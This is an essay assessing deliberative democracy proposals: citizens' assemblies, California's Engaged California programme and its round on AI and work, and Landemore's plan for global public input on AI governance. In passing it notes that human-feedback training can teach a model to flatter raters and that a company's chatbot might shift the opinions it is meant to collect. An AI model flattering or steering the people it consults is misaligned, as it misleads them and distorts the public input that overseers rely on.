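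It is less clear whether the warmer feelings lasted. Norman Bradburn, one of the researchers, told Democracy Journal that they did, but PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) describes the moderation of political attitudes only as a short-run effect.

Participants' interest in politics did last. They followed the 2020 campaign more closely than the control group, knew more about who controlled Congress and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. They also voted differently. Just before the election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. The researchers checked whether different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups and found no sign of it. They think that the weekend made moderate, less engaged voters more interested in politics, and that the same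 effect might help the Republicans in another election.

A writer for Democracy Journal who observed an online deliberative poll about electoral reform concluded that conservatives would have good reason to fear the method, because calm discussion tends to favour reforms that their leaders oppose. Republican strategists might therefore oppose such polls without waiting for more evidence. Gardels needs both parties to accept his mediating institutions as neutral, and balanced briefing papers may not be enough to achieve this if one side keeps losing ground.

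Another worry is that researchers and issue experts chose what to discuss in these American polls. An advisory committee with opposing views vetted the Dallas materials for balance, and more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. But these precautions don't ensure that the topics themselves are chosen fairly.

Fishkin's team has run online deliberations with up to 1,000 people in 104 groups. NORC's *America in One Room* reports a similar convergence of opinion among more than 900 Americans who discussed climate and energy online in 2021. The software could handle many more participants, but recruiting them is harder. Alice Siu, Fishkin's colleague, told Democracy Journal that an attempt to enlist adults for further events had stalled because too few accepted.

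### A second reading for ballot measures

Gardels's policy jury is mostly a proposal. He imagines thousands of jurors who would hear expert witnesses and return a verdict for or against a policy. Existing citizens' juries have up to about two dozen members.

Gardels wants California to copy Oregon's citizens' initiative review, which applies the same idea to ballot measures. He calls it a "second reading", like the one a legislature's second chamber gives a bill to catch unintended consequences and amend or reject bad ideas. California initiatives go to voters without any such check by fellow citizens. A citizens' panel could suggest amendments before sponsors collect signatures, and the state could print the panel's findings in the voter guide.

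Comparing the review to a second chamber slightly overstates its power. A second chamber can stop a bill, but the panel would only advise, since sponsors could ignore its amendments and voters could ignore its findings. This is also its main appeal, because it matters less that voters cannot remove the panel when they make the decision themselves.

Every voter could read the review's findings, which also partly answers the complaint that deliberation changes only the participants. But Fishkin and colleagues note that when deliberative polls tested information separately from discussion, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. A short verdict from fellow citizens might still work better than a briefing paper, because voters could use it as a cue without studying the issue.

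Gardels argues that California, with nearly 40 million people, needs much larger panels than Oregon, with about 4 million. But how closely a random sample resembles a population depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, so two dozen people would represent Oregon about as badly as they would California. Larger panels would be better in both states, and Californians may well trust them more.

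### What governments did with the recommendations

Gardels's most dramatic example came from France. After the yellow vest protests over fuel taxes, President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 people chosen by lot to find ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. They met over seven weekends, and Macron promised to take their proposals forward "without a filter". By the time Gardels wrote about the convention in July 2020, days after it reported, Macron had committed nearly $17 billion and pledged a referendum on any constitutional changes.

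Parliament passed a climate law in 2021 that weakened many of the convention's proposals, and the referendum never took place because the two houses could not agree on the wording. According to Democracy Journal, Macron ignored the most far-reaching of the 149 proposals, and the participants gave the government's response 3 out of 10.

President Moon Jae-in of South Korea kept a similar promise. He had campaigned against nuclear power, but in 2017 he agreed in advance to accept the result of a deliberative poll on whether to go on building two reactors. The participants voted to finish the reactors and to reduce nuclear power over time. Moon had asked a narrow question that his government could settle, whereas the 149 proposals Macron received needed money, action by ministries, and the support of a parliament that had made no promise to back them.

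Ireland avoided this problem by letting the voters decide. A citizens' assembly recommended removing the ban on abortion from the constitution, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters agreed. Gardels cites this as proof that deliberation can bridge the deepest divisions. In March 2024, however, Irish voters heavily rejected amendments on the family and on care, two areas where a later assembly had recommended change. The government had altered the assembly's wording on care, so the defeat was not simply a verdict on the assembly's work. But it does show that an assembly can't be relied on to persuade the rest of the country, and that a referendum gives the public a real check on assembly members it never elected.

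Belgium's panel on artificial intelligence had less chance of influencing a decision. In early 2024, while the country held the presidency of the EU's Council, it brought together 60 people, chosen through more than 16,000 invitations, for three months of discussion. Writing before the panel had finished, Gardels conceded that its advice was not binding but thought the authorities would have to take it seriously because they had commissioned it so publicly. The recommendations were due to go to Belgian and European leaders on 25 May, four days after EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act, the Union's main law on the subject. That was too late to shape the text, though the panel could still hope to influence how governments applied it.

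Permanent assemblies seem to do better. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, 1,500 residents receive invitations each year and 30 take part. According to Gardels, the regional parliament must consider how to enact their recommendations, and the process has led to a ban on mobile phones in middle schools and money to recruit young people into nursing. These are modest local measures that a parliament can adopt with little opposition.

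The Paris Citizens' Assembly, which the city made permanent in 2021, has gone furthest. Each year 100 residents chosen by lot work on the city's problems. In the 2023–2024 session, on homelessness and greener streets, they wrote a "Citizen Bill" with civil servants and politicians from different factions, and the city council passed it. In *Government ‘With’ The People*, Gardels presents this as a model and quotes Claudia Chwalisz on why it succeeded. One reason is that officials help draft the bill, so they need less time to review it afterwards.

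Officials who help write a bill are more likely to pass it. But they can steer the citizens away from anything the council would dislike, which filters out proposals at the start, where outsiders are less likely to notice. Gardels borrows Tang's phrase about government "with" the people instead of merely "for" them. The sortition blog Equality by Lot mocked this as advice to benevolent elites for whom government "by the people" is clearly a "non-starter".

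### Results or cynicism

Most of these bodies only advise, which worries Gardels. In *Government ‘With’ The People* he argues that citizens are busy, and that if a government asks for their time, "the process must produce results that matter". Otherwise, he warns, they will conclude that the exercise was for show, and become more cynical and more open to demagogues. C.L. Kao, who co-founded the hacker community that built vTaiwan, warned MIT Technology Review of a similar danger, "openwashing".

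Gardels says that advisory bodies are beginning to gain binding force, but in most of his examples officials can still reject what citizens propose. In Ostbelgien and Paris, the citizens' ideas took effect because elected members voted for them. In Barcelona, whose online platform he also praises, officials must accept, amend or reject a recommendation and give their reasons, which makes it harder to ignore citizens quietly. Mongolian law requires a deliberative poll before any change to the constitution, though Gardels does not say that parliament must follow the result.

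A good reason not to let an assembly chosen by lot make law is that voters would have no way to punish it for a bad one. Gardels's preferred solution is to let assemblies put proposals directly to a binding referendum. Voters would then make the final decision, but the assembly would decide what they voted on. Critics had already objected to the Think Long Committee's council having that power. Requiring elected officials to reply publicly to an assembly's proposals avoids the problem, because the officials make the decision and have to defend it.

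The link between weak results and cynicism is also less certain than Gardels suggests. The French participants' score of 3 out of 10 supports him. But America in One Room had no official standing, and its participants became more engaged in politics, an effect researchers could still detect a year later. In the later poll on electoral reform, which had no official standing either, the share of Republicans satisfied with American democracy rose from 19% to 50%. The organisers had not promised to act on the results, whereas Macron had. Broken promises may make people more cynical than a lack of power does. If so, a government that only wants advice can avoid much of the damage by saying so at the start.

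## Using AI for public deliberation, and deliberating about AI

Gardels has more at stake in Engaged California than in any of the foreign assemblies he praises, because his own institute helped build it. In *Strengthening The Connective Tissue Of Democracy*, his column on the programme's launch in February 2025, he disclosed that the Berggruen Institute had spent two years developing it with the governor's office and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He also wrote that California was now the largest jurisdiction in the world to hold online deliberation "at a scale commensurate with social networks". The programme has since completed three rounds, the third of which was about AI itself.

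### What the model does and what people do

The state's Office of Data and Innovation runs the programme. Engaged California's *What we heard* lists four steps. Residents sign up and share their experience and concerns, then hear what others think and look for common ground. Officials review the contributions and use them to make action plans. In the first round, residents looked for common ground by voting on policy options. In 2026 the office added live discussions in small groups.

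Officials use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help review the comments. According to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*, staff can ask it questions in plain language, such as which themes are emerging, and it sorts and condenses the comments for the final report. Neither use involves talking to participants or choosing a policy. The office's researchers and analysts test the results, and a dashboard shows them which regions and industries they have not heard from.

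Sorting comments still takes judgement. Officials say the approach has helped them find policy ideas in comments that people had not written as proposals. But someone who writes that their employer has started logging their keystrokes may want a law against it, or a union, or only to complain, so any policy idea that a model or an official draws from that comment is a guess.

### Fires, offices and AI

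The first round concerned recovery from the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. According to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*, the state invited more than 3,000 affected residents to take part. Between March and August they left over 2,500 comments and cast 3,977 votes on policy options, which produced a list of five top needs. The governor's office also counts 19 recommendations for government action.

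The most detailed assessment is *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California* by Micah Weinberg (2025), a scholar at Carnegie California. He found that the round was quick and that people stayed civil on a subject that could easily have turned bitter. He thought brief written exchanges suited people who had just been through a disaster but could not settle hard trade-offs. He also wanted a more representative mix of participants, payment for their time, better background material and a public record of how officials had used what they heard. Weinberg helped design the programme, according to the author note on Marino and Weinberg (2026), so his praise should be given somewhat less weight, though this is probably less of a concern for his criticisms.

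In the second round, in July 2025, the state asked its employees how to make government more efficient. More than 1,450 took part and offered over 2,500 ideas, which the office sorted into 10 themes and 65 subthemes. Industry Insider's *ODI Shares Results of Latest Engaged California Conversation* describes the round as a ten-week survey. It was closer to a staff suggestion box than to democratic deliberation, though it may well have been useful.

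The third round was the first open to every Californian. The questionnaire ran from 7 May to 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). It asked people how AI had affected their jobs, what they expected it to do to the economy and what the government should do about it. Small-group discussions followed. The programme gave participants a civility pledge and a glossary of AI terms, which warns that a language model "can sound confident even when it's wrong". A glossary helps people follow a discussion, but unlike the briefing papers in a deliberative poll, it doesn't set out the case for and against a policy.

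More than 2,700 people took part, and Governor Gavin Newsom released the report on 13 October. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most strongly supported holding AI companies responsible for any damage they do, limiting the harm AI's use of resources does to residents and the environment, and setting rules on safe uses of AI. One participant wanted transparency about data centres, and another wanted developers to test models for bias before releasing them.

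None of the three themes is specifically about jobs, though the questionnaire was. That could be a good sign, because it suggests participants could change the subject. It could also mean the round attracted people who already had strong views about AI companies.

Newsom had ordered state agencies in May to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable", which gives them wide discretion. He released the report with less than three months left in office, so his successor will make most of the decisions.

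### A law without a duty to reply

The programme will outlast him. Newsom signed AB 2103, which writes Engaged California into state law, on 19 September 2026, according to the bill tracker GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026). The Assembly had approved the final text by 79 votes to 0. From January 2027 the Office of Data and Innovation must maintain a platform for deliberation, but it only has to hold a deliberation if an authorised official picks a topic and either the legislature provides money, another state body pays, or the governor has declared an emergency.

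The speaker of the Assembly, the Senate's president pro tem and the secretary of government operations can pick topics, but ordinary Californians cannot. In Taiwan, by contrast, a petition on the Join platform can force an agency to reply.

California's new law does not require agencies to respond to the public's recommendations, only to help with outreach and supply data. In 2025 Gardels wrote that agencies were "obliged to respond in a timely manner", and that the plan was for government to act within two months. The office must tell the legislature's budget committee each year whether officials carried out earlier recommendations and whether these worked, but agencies do not have to explain their decisions to the people who took part.

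### How many people is a social network?

California has about 39 million residents, so the 2,700 participants in the AI round were about one in 14,000. The share who deliberated was smaller still, because only some participants went on from the questionnaire to the live discussions. Gardels's claim may be a fair forecast of what the software could handle, but it is wrong by several orders of magnitude as a description of what California has done.

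This would matter less if the participants were a random sample instead of volunteers, because a random sample of 2,700 would measure most opinions in the state to within about two percentage points. The California Governor's Office promised discussion groups "reflective of the California workforce" in *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026), and the Office of Data and Innovation announced a lottery among respondents who had said they were interested. A lottery among volunteers can balance occupations or regions, but it can't bring in people who don't want to talk about AI. Engaged California therefore has neither the numbers of a social network nor the representativeness of a deliberative poll, and it needs at least one of them before its results can show much about what Californians in general want.

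### Why the public should decide what AI is for

Gardels's 2026 essay moves from using AI in deliberation to deliberating about AI. He argues that algorithms are turning the public's information into "the productive capacity of the future", so the public must have a say in how society uses the result. This argument bases the right to be heard on having supplied data, so people who have written little online would have the weakest claim. A simpler reason to give people a voice is that AI will affect them, and most of what he quotes with approval fits that reason better.

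Gardels also compares public input to a training method. He writes that models hallucinate and leave things out, and need "reinforcement learning from human feedback" as a corrective. For society, he says, this means inviting public deliberation into what has been the domain of technology companies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two or more of a model's answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model so that the second scores its answers highly.

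Human feedback is an odd remedy for false claims, because raters who don't know the facts may prefer a confident error, and the method can teach a model to flatter them. The raters also don't deliberate. Each records a preference, usually alone, and the developer combines the results, as in a poll. Gardels insists that Engaged California, by contrast, is "not glorified polling". The developer chooses the raters, writes their instructions and decides what to do with their answers, so human feedback is a good example of the arrangement he wants to end.

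The comparison also fails in the other direction. People's ratings change a model's behavior once a company trains the model on them, but citizens' recommendations don't automatically change a law or a product.

### Landemore's three tiers

Gardels takes his plan from Hélène Landemore, whom he quotes at length. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she would prefer a slow, in-person process in as many countries as possible. But she fears that AI is moving too fast for that, so she proposes a "global constitution for AI" in three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the one before.

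In the first, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models would condense the answers into a draft within months, with separate results for regions that disagree. In the second, people around the world would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitating, and could replace parts of it. In the third, local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

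The resulting document would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments that violate it face some consequences. She expects countries that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and to chips on favourable terms. But someone would have to withhold these, and the countries with the most chips and research are among those the document would most need to restrain.

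She concedes that the first tier would have limited legitimacy, since chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity. She answers that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. But that correction took more than 130 years in the United States, so it is a poor precedent for a plan that assumes there is no time to wait.

Gardels leaves out this concession, along with Landemore's appeal to governments and the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the technology companies do not end up owning the process. His version is mostly an appeal to chief executives. He adds that Engaged California is "in effect" already carrying out the second tier. It does hold live discussions, but in small groups of volunteers in one state.

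### What the companies have tried

Landemore tells Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that his researchers have already proved that the first tier can work and scale. She cites two very different projects as evidence. In one, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. Landemore reports that this model was less biased in some areas than the company's standard model. Democracy Technologies, which covered the project at the time, describes it as a new experimental version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

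In the second project, in 2025, an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. The questions included how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. This was closer to customer research than the first project, which let the public write rules but was small and confined to one country. Neither project shows that a company can let the public write rules on a large, global scale. Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, came from a small internal team, with advice from outside experts and the model itself.

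OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants in 2023 and paid them to build prototypes for consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

Meta has organized the most actual deliberation. Its 2022 Community Forum, run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Landemore says two later forums on generative AI had more than 1,000 participants each. Tech Policy Press' *Let the public govern AI* reports a total of 1,500 participants from six countries for two forums on chatbots and AI agents. If these are the same forums, that total is lower than Landemore's figures imply. By either count, the forums on AI were much smaller than the one on harassment.

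These pilots show that companies can run such consultations cheaply enough to try them, but are weak evidence that public objections would lead a company to change a product it wants to sell.

### Who checks the summary?

Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that the software is ready for large-scale deliberation but governments are not. Public bodies lack staff who can evaluate AI tools, so they depend on vendors and often give up the right to audit them. Election technology has international monitoring norms, but deliberation software has almost none.

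His most concrete worry is that summaries lose uncommon views. Suppose 10,000 people comment on a transit plan, and 200 of them are worried about one immigrant neighbourhood. A model may fold those 200 comments into a general category such as "community impact", and readers of the summary won't know that anyone raised the concern. The scoring rule in Polis gives small groups some protection, but a summary written by a language model follows no such rule.

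California replies that it publishes its raw data, code and methods so that outsiders can repeat the sorting. Weinberg would go further, showing participants how the software classified their comments and letting them correct the summary before officials receive it.

California's comment rounds are still small enough that checking the model's work by hand should not be hard. At two minutes each, one person could read all 2,500 comments from the fires round in about two working weeks, although Weinberg writes that a subject as complex as rebuilding after the fires needs a kind of analysis that only AI can do at scale. The state could have both people and the model sort every comment, and publish the cases where they disagreed. It would then know how far to trust the model if a later round attracts half a million comments.

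### Groups that last

A more basic objection applies even to a perfect summary. *AI and democratic publics*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that researchers who combine AI with randomly chosen assemblies are trying to have democracy without politics. On this view, people mostly take part in politics as members of groups, such as unions, churches and parties, and work out what they want by acting together. Groups that expect to meet again have a reason to compromise and accept defeat that a few hundred strangers talking for a weekend don't have.

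One of the essay's examples is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donors' families forced their way in. Their interests were strong and conflicting, since the weight given to age or medical history could decide who lived. It took a decade to reach a rough consensus that most of them could accept.

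Landemore could fairly reply that decisions about AI can't wait a decade, and Engaged California supplements organised politics rather than replacing it. But the kidney debate included a body of people who would notice if officials ignored the agreement, which her first two tiers lack. Gardels has seen this work himself, since the coalition he admired for winning California's 2014 initiative reform was made up of lasting organisations. On AI and work, unions and professional associations could play the same part by pressing agencies to act on the recommendations after the discussion groups end.

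### When the company holds the consultation

A more serious weakness of Landemore's first tier is that the company under discussion would own the chatbot that asks the questions, the records of the answers and the model that summarises them. Chatbots can also shift people's opinions in open conversation, so the chatbot might change the views it was meant to collect. Landemore suggests that several models could work on the draft together and record their disagreements, but she admits that a few companies would still control them all.

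In *We need to democratize AI*, written after OpenAI's board fired and reinstated Sam Altman in 2023, she and John Tasioulas argued that citizens' assemblies should hold AI companies accountable, because neither the companies nor slow-moving governments could be relied on. In 2026 she instead asks the companies to start the process, because nobody else can reach a billion people in a week. She is right about their reach, but an outside body could use it without letting the companies write the questions or the summary.

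Some critics would keep the companies out of the founding role. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that only an independent founder can write rules that bind the powerful, and assigns that role to civil society. Independence has drawbacks too, since vTaiwan came to depend on a handful of volunteers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, objects that a thorough company constitution appears to settle questions that ought to stay open to democratic argument. A constitution with a billion contributors could also appear to settle them, especially if the slower tiers for revising it were never set up.

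*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* proposes a way for people outside a company to challenge its decisions. Consultation alone cannot provide this, because the company chooses when to consult and on which subjects. A right to contest would let a worker or a patients' group raise a subject the company had left out.

People who move between the two sides make independence even harder. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a key figure in designing Engaged California, has become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and says democracies must set the terms for AI. Gardels calls this a good sign. Cuéllar may well help advance Landemore's proposal, but he now works for one of the companies that participants in California's AI round want to hold accountable.

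AB 2103 deals with this kind of conflict better than either Gardels or Landemore does. It lets outside organisations fund Engaged California but bars funders from helping to choose the topic or taking part in the deliberation. That rule would bind the Berggruen Institute if it became a funder. Under the same rule, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta could pay for the consultation in Landemore's first tier and carry it on their chatbots, but somebody else would decide what to ask.
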